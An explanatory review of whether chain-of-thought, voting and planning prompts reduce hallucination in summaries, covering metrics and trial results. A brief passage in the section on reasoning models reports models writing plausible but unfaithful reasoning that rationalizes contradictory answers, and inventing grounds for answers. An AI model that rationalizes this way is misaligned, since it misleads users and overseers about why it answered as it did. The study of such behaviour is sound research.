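# Chain-of-thought, self-consistency and planning prompts as ways to reduce hallucination in generated text

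## Hallucination against a source and how it is measured

Hallucination is content in a language model's output that the source does not support or, where there is no source, that the facts do not support. Researchers have studied it most closely in tasks that come with a source. In summarization, the model writes a shorter account of a document. In table-to-text generation, it turns a table or a list of records into prose. In answering from a document, it has to draw the answer from the text that accompanies the question. In a closed-book task, there is no such text, and the model answers from what it learned in training.

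The errors are easy to overlook because the sentences around them read well. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a short table about Frank Lino, with his date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". The generated text described him as a criminal defense attorney, an occupation not in the table.

Several kinds of prompt (the written instruction given to a model) are meant to reduce hallucinations. Some have the model reason or plan before it writes, and others collect several drafts and keep what the drafts have in common. How well they work depends partly on what counts as a hallucination, which researchers have never agreed on.

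### Contradiction, addition and truth

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The paper divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the document and so usually contradict it, and extrinsic ones, which add information that the document does not contain.

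Their annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries written by machines and one written by a journalist. Hallucinations appeared in more than 70% of the machine summaries and 77% of the journalists' summaries, mostly as added information that was not in the article. The journalist's summary is the article's original opening sentence, and it can include facts that the rest of the article leaves out. Models trained on these pairs therefore learn to add information that the source does not contain. Li and colleagues report that annotators judged PEGASUS, a summarization model of that period, unfaithful in 61% of its summaries on the BBC dataset, called XSum, and in 13% on a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories.

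Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the output. Factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful. When a summary repeats an error in its source, it is faithful but not factual.

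True statements that a summary adds to its source are the hardest to classify. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on them and were willing to accept them where they improve the summary. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, count accurate background as an inconsistency if the document doesn't contain it. They could defend this on practical grounds, since most additions by summarizers of the time were false. Maynez and colleagues had put the share at over 90%.

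That defence is weaker for later models, which have more world knowledge. Bao and colleagues had experts label 660 summaries by ten models, with a separate label, "benign", for hallucinations that a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them. When only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a rate of 49% and ranks fourth of the ten. When questionable and benign ones also count, its rate is 84% and it ties for seventh. A prompt that only stopped a model from adding background knowledge could therefore lower the measured rate sharply when benign hallucinations count, but not at all when only unwanted ones do.

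Papers also disagree on what "extrinsic" means. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefine it as inconsistency with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly uses "extrinsic" for failures to recall what the model should know. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the older meaning, an addition that goes beyond the source, but extends "intrinsic" to cover reasoning errors. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are plainer and avoid this confusion.

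### One article and four prompts

Take this invented news item:

> A museum in Lisbon closed its east wing on 3 March because of water damage in two galleries. The city council has set aside €4 million for repairs. The museum's director expects the wing to reopen in September. The west wing remains open.

And this faulty summary:

> A museum in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, has closed a wing because of water damage. A burst pipe caused the damage. The council has set aside €4 million for repairs. The director expects the wing to reopen in December.

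The summary's "December" contradicts the article. The burst pipe is an unsupported addition because the article gives no cause for the water, though a pipe may have burst. "The capital of Portugal" is true but does not appear in the article. If the summary had called the galleries "flooded", annotators might have disagreed about whether that was an error. Bao and colleagues use the label "questionable" for such cases.

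The usual baseline is a direct prompt. For example, the prompt tells the model to summarize the article in four sentences, and the model does so in one pass.

A chain-of-thought prompt asks for intermediate reasoning before the output. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe two common forms. One includes a few examples with the reasoning written out, and the other only adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". For the museum story, the model might first write that only the east wing is shut and that the article gives a month for reopening but no cause for the damage, and then write the summary.

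Self-consistency can use the same prompt wording, with the model answering several times with some randomness and a separate step keeping what most of the drafts share. If four out of five drafts give September and one gives December, September is kept. For a short answer, this is a simple majority vote. For a summary, someone has to choose what to vote on, such as individual claims, and then assemble a text from the winners. Some papers also use the name "self-consistency" for judge selection, in which a model reads the drafts and picks the best one by a rubric. This method involves no vote, so a claim that appears in only one draft can end up in the final text.

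In plan-then-write prompting, the model first produces an outline, a list of entities or a set of questions, and then writes a text that follows it. In the museum example, the plan might list the Lisbon museum, the east wing, 3 March, water damage, €4 million and September. The second instruction asks for a summary that covers those items and nothing else.

### Reasoning models, and another meaning of "faithful"

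In much of the literature, a chain of thought is "faithful" if the reasoning a model writes down is the real cause of its answer, regardless of whether it agrees with a source document. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse this sense with faithfulness to a source. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested the causal sense by asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "no" to both and produced a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments was probably a rationalization. The rate ranged from almost zero to 13% of question pairs, the figure for GPT-4o-mini. This test doesn't measure faithfulness to a source, because a model could fail it and still write a summary that the article fully supports, or report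 its reasoning accurately and still get the article wrong.

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt tells it to think step by step. Wang and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the leading examples. Such models differ from ordinary chat models in their training, though Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a simple program rewards the answers it can verify.

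An experimenter can instead keep the model and the question the same and change the thinking budget, a setting that limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may use for reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with budgets of 1,024 and 64,000 tokens. With the small budget, it gave inconsistent answers on only 2 of 4,834 question pairs. It did slightly worse with the large budget. On some questions that it had declined to answer with the small budget for lack of information, it reasoned for longer and invented grounds for a yes or a no.

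### Measuring it

ROUGE, the oldest measure in common use, compares the output with a reference summary, usually written by a person, and not with the source. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference for the museum story includes "The director expects the wing to reopen in September". The faulty sentence with December shares eight of those nine words and scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1, while a correct paraphrase, "Reopening is planned for autumn", scores close to zero. Where the references contain additions, as most do in XSum, a model can score higher by hallucinating in the same style.

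Maynez and colleagues compared such scores with their annotators' judgments of faithfulness. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.20 with those judgments, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. ROUGE does better at ranking whole systems. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) used another annotated collection, FRANK, which covers nine summarization systems. ROUGE-1 ranked those systems in nearly the same order as people did (0.88), though its correlation on single summaries was only 0.32. The systems differed widely in quality, while two prompts for the same model may differ much less, so the good ranking is weak evidence that ROUGE can compare prompts.

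**Entailment metrics** check generated text against its source using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Laban and colleagues found that a model for this task fails when given a whole document at once. In their example, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the document implied a summary whose last sentence had no support. Their method, SummaC, pairs every document sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the best entailment score for each summary sentence and averages the results. In the same example, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would have scored 0.985. A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small learned layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, because a single outlier can otherwise determine that sentence's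 score. This version classified 74.4% of summaries correctly on their benchmark, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally.

Comparing single sentences works poorly when a summary sentence combines facts from several places in the article, because no one source sentence implies it. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares each output sentence with every chunk, and again averages the best scores. Its scoring model was also trained on more varied data, 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task. On the SummaC benchmark, it gave a consistent summary a higher score than an inconsistent one about 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the learned version of SummaC.

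Both metrics measure only entailment. December and the burst pipe would both get low scores, which wouldn't show that one is a contradiction and the other an addition. A true addition would also score low. Because the scores are averaged, one false sentence in a summary of twenty hardly changes the result. Worse, Maynez and colleagues point out that a summary can score well on this kind of measure by copying, since any document entails its own first sentence. A prompt that makes a model quote more will raise its entailment score even if the summary becomes useless.

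**Question-answering metrics** test the output piece by piece. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) breaks the procedure into four steps. The program picks a noun phrase from the summary, such as "December". It generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "When does the director expect the wing to reopen?" It answers the question from the source, which gives "September". Then it scores how well the two answers match. For "a burst pipe", the source contains no answer, so the score is zero.

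In a question-answering metric, a badly worded question may have no answer in the source even when the summary is correct, so QAFactEval first discards any question that cannot be answered from the summary. Other questions are too easy to reveal an error. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues claimed that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine it was, and the article also gave the answer "coal", so the metric detected no error. The question-answering measure in that study had a correlation of only 0.04 with human judgments. QAFactEval, which has better components, reached 0.84 in the comparison by Song and colleagues, although on a different dataset, so question-answering metrics can range from nearly worthless to quite good. Fabbri and colleagues also found that these metrics and entailment metrics detect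 partly different errors and work better in combination. The two can therefore disagree, as metrics do in some trials of planning.

**Model judges** replace the special-purpose program with a general language model and a rubric. In *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turns the criteria into evaluation steps, works through them and fills in a score, without a reference summary. Chain of thought is therefore part of the measurement method. A single score for a whole summary does not show how many sentences are wrong or in what way, so Song and colleagues built FineSurE. Its judge assigns each sentence to one of nine categories: seven kinds of error, "other error" and "no error". The faithfulness score is the share of sentences with no error, which for the museum summary is one in four, or 25%.

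FineSurE adds two scores that depend on a list of key facts. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that match a key fact. These scores matter for any method that makes a model cautious, because a summary containing only the sentence about the €4 million would be 100% faithful but leave out nearly the whole story.

The newer judges were not clearly better at measuring faithfulness itself. In Song and colleagues' results on FRANK, the correlation with human scores on single summaries was 0.84 for both G-Eval and QAFactEval, and 0.83 for FineSurE and SummaC. FineSurE does provide more detail. It sorted sentences into faulty and sound with 86% accuracy, again with the two classes weighted equally. On the summaries in FaithBench, GPT-4o as a judge was right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Bao and colleagues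 had picked summaries on which popular detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed, so this figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries. It does show that a judge can miss a subtle error, and side-by-side comparisons of prompts suggest that judges tend to be too generous.

The finest unit in use is the atomic claim, the smallest statement in a text that somebody can check on its own. *FActScore* (2023) breaks an output into such claims, checks each against a chosen body of knowledge and reports the share that it supports. The museum summary breaks into about seven:

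- the museum is in Lisbon
- Lisbon is the capital of Portugal
- the museum has closed a wing
- water damage was the reason
- a burst pipe caused the damage
- the council has set aside €4 million for repairs
- the director expects the wing to reopen in December

The article supports four of the seven claims, so the summary scores 57%, more than twice its score when whole sentences were checked. If the checker may also consult an encyclopedia, the claim about the capital of Portugal counts as supported and the score rises to 71%.

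The method measures only precision. *FActScore* notes that a model which writes fewer facts, or often declines to answer, may score higher without being more useful. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The second assumption is false for the museum's visitors, who would mind a wrong reopening date far more than a stray remark about Portugal.

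Checking by hand is slow and expensive, and people do not always agree. FRANK had three annotators per summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.58 on whether a text was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error. Even the FaithBench annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, sometimes showed no agreement in the first round and reached a usable level only after meeting to discuss their differences.

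## Why reasoning, voting and planning might reduce hallucination

A direct prompt takes the model straight from the source to the summary, while chain-of-thought and plan-then-write prompts put another text in between. Call the source d, the summary s and the text in between z. The probability that the model produces a particular summary is then

p(s|d) = Σ_z p(z|d) × p(s|z,d)

The formula multiplies the probability of each intermediate text z the model might write by the probability of the summary given that text, then adds up the results. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, describe reasoning cues, extracted sentences and plans in much the same way, as extra text that the model uses along with the document. The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds whether or not z helps. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes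 that the resulting probabilities differ from those of the same model answering directly. The output can therefore get better or worse.

According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), writing an intermediate text z improves the output only if the direct route from input to output is harder to model than the two shorter routes, from input to z and from z to output. When the task has a source, the source must also support z. The model writes z from the article about the Lisbon museum, so z contains no new information about the museum and can only put the article's content into a more usable form or misstate it.

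As an invented example, suppose that a direct prompt gets the reopening month right 90% of the time. Now suppose that the model first writes the month in a note. After a correct note, the summary is right 98% of the time. After a wrong one, the model recovers the right month from the article only 10% of the time. The note then has to be right about 91% of the time to match the direct prompt's accuracy. If the note is right 85% of the time, the summary's accuracy falls to 85%.

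Yuan and Zhang describe a WikiHow article that recommends cutting vegetables into pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but allows longer pieces if people will eat them raw. In one method, GPT-4.1 summarized the article chunk by chunk and then used those partial summaries to guide a full one. The full summary gave two to three inches as the length for all pieces. With a direct prompt, the same model kept the distinction between cooked and raw vegetables.

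### Reasoning in steps

One argument for reasoning is that several small decisions can be easier than one large one. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering as a choice among N possible answers. In its theory, the error grows in proportion to N to the power 2/k, where k is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. If k is 4, the error grows with the square root of N. A single choice among 10,000 answers has an error of 100 in arbitrary units, while four successive choices among ten options have a total error of about 13. With only four possible answers, splitting the choice increases the error from 2 for a single choice to about 2.8 for two successive choices between two options.

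The theory assumes that each input has one correct output, so it doesn't fit summaries well, because a document has many acceptable summaries. It fits a single detail, such as a month, better. But the museum article names only two months, and the theory predicts that extra steps do harm when there are so few options.

Chain-of-thought prompting may also reduce hallucination because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", were often wrong, and then made up support for the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. When shown such claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false. Prompting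 the models to reason first, by adding "Let's think step by step", removed all errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights.

The reasoning could still go wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that built on an earlier one. In one flight question, ChatGPT contradicted the prompt within its chain of thought. It wrote that a city had three outgoing flights, though the prompt listed two, and then continued its reasoning with the nonexistent flight.

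A simple model of this risk gives every step the same error rate ε, so a chain of T steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ten steps and an error rate of 3%, that probability is 0.97^10, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that such formulas assume that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Applying the formula to a summary also assumes that an error in the reasoning reaches the output, but a mistake about a detail that the summary leaves out doesn't affect it.

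Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The error rate was not constant either. Models, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not show this effect, but the record left out their earlier reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an error inside one long chain.

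The 3% in the example may also be far too high for easy steps. GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers from the dictionary in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which is about one error in 10,000 steps by the formula. Deciding whether an article implies a cause for water damage is less mechanical than looking up a number, so its error rate could be much higher.

Early errors do not always spread. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and falsified the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth. Of the facts after that sentence, 91.2% were correct, compared with 90.8% when it was left unchanged. The result probably differs from the prime number case because a wrong birth date does not affect the films listed later, while a model that has answered "not prime"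 needs to give a factor. Steps in a chain of thought often depend on earlier steps, as the factor depends on that answer. Models also tend to repeat wrong answers already in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, after putting wrong answers into the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

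Long reasoning may also make the model rely less on its source. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that the end of a long summary is usually its least faithful part. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the average entailment score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Most of the models tested gave more weight to their own earlier text as the summary grew. Mistral 7B did not, and its summaries showed no consistent decline. This is only a correlation across four models, and applying it to reasoning is a conjecture because the study covered long summaries. *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same mechanism for questions about videos, where a chain of thought often lowered accuracy on simple perception but helped with counting. The effect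 may be weaker with text, because a video is a harder source for a language model than a news article.

### Voting on claims

Any single chain or draft can go wrong by chance. Voting is meant to remove such errors by sampling several chains or drafts and counting the answers they reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for problems with short answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They assumed that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They restricted the method to answers from a fixed set, because voting on free text first requires a test of whether two outputs agree.

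In a summary, the vote can be on claims. Suppose that the model writes five drafts independently, and that a claim has probability p of appearing in each. It appears in at least three of them with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A true claim that appears in 80% of drafts has a 94% chance of surviving the vote, while a false one that appears in 30% has a 16% chance. If the article gives rise to eight such true claims and four such false ones, an average draft contains 6.4 true and 1.2 false claims, so about 84% of its claims are true. Among the claims that survive the vote, about 92% are true.

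However, p measures only how often the model writes a claim, not whether the claim is true. If only 30% of drafts mention that the museum's west wing remains open, the vote will usually delete that true fact. A systematic error that appears in 80% of drafts survives 94% of the time, so it is more common after the vote than before. Adding drafts makes this worse, because any claim with p above one half becomes almost certain to survive and any claim with p below one half becomes almost certain to disappear. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for short answers, where extra samples only strengthen the wrong vote if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

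### Errors that repeat across drafts

The calculation also assumed that the drafts are independent. Suppose instead that the false claim's 30% is an average over many articles. For three articles in ten, every draft contains an error of this kind, and for the other seven, none does. Voting then leaves the error rate at 30%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes this dependence with a correlation ρ between the errors in different samples. Voting helps most when ρ is 0 and not at all when ρ is 1. If the drafts all share the same outcome half the time and are independent the other half, the false claim remains after voting 23% of the time, compared with 16% when the drafts are always independent.

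Repeated errors are common in closed-book tasks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further samples all agreed with it. Larger models made about as many of these constant errors as smaller models, though far fewer errors that varied between samples. A detector based on disagreement between samples failed to identify the constant errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.46 on constant errors, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied.

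Models can also give wrong answers when they have the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first checked which facts a model could reliably produce and then rephrased the prompt. The models, which all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases, despite having shown that they could give the right one. Similarly, when models write from a source, several drafts could add "burst pipe" because it is such a typical cause of water damage, even though the article doesn't give a cause.

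Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that the majority answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between how consistent a model's answers were and whether the majority answer was correct. But when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA Diamond question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The samples came from students who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. In a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

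Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If three out of four wrong answers are the same, for example, the rate is 0.5. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems. It also made the models right more often, so there were 2.7 times fewer problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall gain from voting changed little. Voting may do little for very strong models in any case. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from voting over five samples on an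 official law school admission test, because their few errors were the same each time.

Using drafts from different models may avoid some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice questions allow few different errors, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A written summary allows more, but its drafts all come from the same article, and an ambiguous sentence in it could cause the same error in every draft.

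Unlike majority voting, judge selection needs only one good draft. If an error appears in 80% of independent drafts, at least one of five drafts will be free of it 67% of the time. A perfect judge that looked only for this error would find that draft, while a majority vote would keep the error 94% of the time. A judge that misses the error can't use it to choose between drafts, and no judge can avoid an error that appears in every draft.

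### Writing from a plan

For a summary written from a plan, let g be the share of its claims that come from the plan, q the share of plan items that the source supports, and r the share of the remaining claims that it supports. Faithfulness is then

gq + (1 − g)r

Suppose that r is 0.75, that the model's faithfulness without a plan is also 0.75, and that 90% of the claims come from the plan (g = 0.9). If the plan is no more accurate than the model's ordinary writing, with q at 0.75, faithfulness stays at 0.75. If q is 0.98, faithfulness rises to about 0.96, and if q is 0.6, it falls to about 0.62. The change is g(q − r), so following a plan closely helps only when the plan is more accurate than what the model would have written without it.

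The same model writes the plan from the same article, so q is not necessarily higher than r. It might be higher because plan items are short enough to copy from the source, and because a person or a program can check six items and remove the unsupported ones before the model writes any prose. Trials are needed to find out how accurate plans are in practice.

The formula also assumes that accurate items always become accurate sentences. A list of names and numbers doesn't show how they relate. From "water damage" and "€4 million", both correct, the model could write that the water caused €4 million of damage, when the article gives that sum as the repair budget. If 5% of the accurate items went wrong in this way, faithfulness in the example would fall from 0.96 to 0.91. The value of r could also change. Zhao and colleagues concluded that long biographies become less accurate mainly because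 the model runs out of facts it knows well. If a plan has already used the best-supported facts, whatever the model adds could be less reliable than its usual writing.

### Compression and derivation

Much of the confidence in these methods comes from mathematics, where the model has to derive an answer that isn't in the question. Yuan and Zhang argue that summarization is different because it calls for "information compression rather than derivation". A faithful summary selects, shortens and rewords what is already in the source. A new statement is often progress in a mathematical solution, but in a summary it is an unsupported addition unless it follows from the source. Yuan and Zhang suggest that methods which split up or filter the source may lead a model to fill gaps that the original source didn't have.

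Results for short answers fit this argument. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct prompts from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, scores averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. They also tested 14 models themselves and found little or no gain on reading comprehension. When they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, most of the benefit came from the calculation and symbol manipulation involved in carrying it out. Summarizing a news story requires hardly any of either. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the benefits as highly dependent on the task.

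Some summaries do require a model to derive facts from the source. A model has to work out the time from March to September to write that the museum's wing will be closed for about six months, and a description of a table often needs a total or difference that isn't in any cell. Reasoning is more likely to help in these cases, but it still may not. Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement from chain of thought on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts.

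## Trials of chain-of-thought prompts

Summarizing rarely requires a model to derive anything, but a chain-of-thought prompt can still direct the model to details in the source. Such prompts usually contain fuller instructions than a direct prompt, and they make the model generate more text. When a trial finds fewer hallucinations, the cause could be the reasoning, the extra computation or the better instructions, and few trials separate these causes.

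### Questions about the article before the summary

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023) introduced Summary Chain-of-Thought (SumCoT) in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*. They believed it was the first use of chain of thought for summarization. The first prompt gives GPT-3 a news article with questions about the important entities, the important dates, the events and their result. The second repeats the article, the questions and the model's answers, with an instruction to combine this information into a summary. The direct prompt was only "Summarize the above article", with "in one sentence" added for the BBC articles.

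The SumCoT trial used 200 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 200 from XSum. SumCoT raised ROUGE-L from 34.3 to 38.7 on the first set and from 25.4 to 30.2 on the second. However, three news experts wrote new reference summaries for the trial and were instructed to include the same four elements that the SumCoT prompts cover. A summary that includes those elements will share more words with the references whether or not it is more faithful.

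One of the articles reported that Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, had let his famously black hair turn white in prison. The direct prompt produced a summary about his hair. The SumCoT summary left out the hair and recounted his arrest, impeachment, sentence and appeal, which the article gave as background. The prompt changed the subject of the summary, which is separate from its faithfulness to the article.

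Human ratings are better evidence. Annotators compared 50 summaries from each dataset with the experts' summaries, scoring them from −3 to 3, with 0 meaning equally good. SumCoT improved the score for consistency with the source from −0.37 to −0.23 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from −0.33 to −0.07 on XSum. Relevance improved more, by 0.44 and 0.34 points. Wang and colleagues did not test a one-step prompt that asked for a summary covering the four elements, so that instruction alone could have produced these gains.

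The question stage also introduced errors. GPT-3 often supplied a date when the article had none. From a report of two arrests at about 19:30, it extracted that time and also "20:00 BST", which it called the day of the document but which appears nowhere in the article. Annotators had listed only 46% of the dates it extracted from the CNN and Daily Mail articles as important, compared with 84% of the events. Some of the other dates were real but minor. About half of all extracted dates appeared in the summaries, so a wrong date had a fair chance of being included.

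Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, adapted the method to news timelines, which list the main events of a long-running story by date. Their system prompts Llama 3 8B with questions about the event, entities, location, date and result in each article, then has it summarize the article with the answers in view. The system chooses dates for the timeline by counting how often the articles mention each date and how many of them describe the same event. For each chosen date, the model drafts a summary, lists causal links between the article summaries and edits the draft to include them. In one example, "Saleh arrives in the United States" becomes "Saleh arrives in the United States for medical treatment". This last step could add hallucinations as well as fix omissions, because two events in the same group of articles are not necessarily cause and effect.

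The trial compared NTS-CoT, whose prompts contain a worked example, with a direct prompt, a direct prompt with one worked example, and a standard chain-of-thought prompt without an example. On a dataset of articles about crises, the direct prompt scored 0.068 on a version of ROUGE-1 that takes dates into account. Adding the example raised the score to 0.091, and NTS-CoT reached 0.094. Adding the example was therefore enough to achieve 88% of NTS-CoT's gain over the direct prompt on this dataset, and 68% and 74% on the other two. Standard chain of thought scored below the direct prompt on two of the three datasets. Removing the causal step from NTS-CoT lowered its score by at most 0.003.

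These scores measure overlap with reference timelines, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. Three student volunteers also compared 217 pairs of summaries from NTS-CoT and LLM-TLS, an earlier timeline system that uses the same language model. They preferred NTS-CoT for faithfulness 68% of the time. In one pair, LLM-TLS wrote that the US Senate convicted Bill Clinton in 1999, while NTS-CoT correctly reported his acquittal. The comparison did not include the direct prompt with an example, so the result favours the system as a whole but does not show that its reasoning steps were responsible.

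### Marking the facts that the reasoning uses

Ordinary chain of thought does not require the model to connect its reasoning to the input. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced highlighted chain of thought to make that connection explicit. The model first copies out the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then reasons towards an answer, putting the same tags around statements that rely on those facts. For example, if asked how long the Lisbon museum's east wing would stay closed, the model might tag "3 March" and "September" in the article, and tag them again where it works out that the closure lasts about six months.

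The baseline was ordinary chain of thought with the same eight worked examples but no tags, so the trial measures only the effect of adding tags, not the benefit of chain of thought over a direct prompt. With tags, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average hallucination score across five datasets of mathematics, logic and reading questions fell from 21.2 to 14.9.

That score comes from SelfCheckGPT, which samples further answers to the same prompt and has a judge model check whether they agree with each sentence of the original. It measures how much the answers vary, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted answers vary less and so score better whether or not they are correct. A second test used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for specific hallucinated passages. In that test, the share of answers with at least one hallucination fell from 28.5% to 24.2% on average, a relative reduction of 15%, compared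 with 30% for the SelfCheckGPT score. On Break, a set of questions about written passages and probably the closest of the five to summarization, the share fell only from 14.5% to 14%.

Part of the benefit comes from copying out the question. Across 17 datasets and two Gemini models, ordinary chain of thought had an accuracy of 85.4%. Repeating the question without tags raised this to 85.9%, and the full method, with tags, reached 87.2%. The researchers also scrambled the tags in the worked examples so that those in the answers no longer matched the right facts. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points but stayed 1.2 points above ordinary chain of thought. More than a third of the gain therefore remained, though the models may have placed their own tags sensibly despite the incorrect examples.

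### Listing claims and evidence

Most of these trials used models that are now old or small, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model summarized 120 sources, 24 from each of five collections: Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and European Union laws. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the model had to list the three to five most important claims in the source, identify the evidence for each and write the summary from that list. Annotators saw the finished summary alongside one written by a person, but not the model's intermediate steps.

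Human summaries beat the models' summaries on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons with the study's default prompt and 65% with chain of thought. The human win rate also fell on informativeness, from 71% to 66%, but rose on conciseness, from 49% to 54%.

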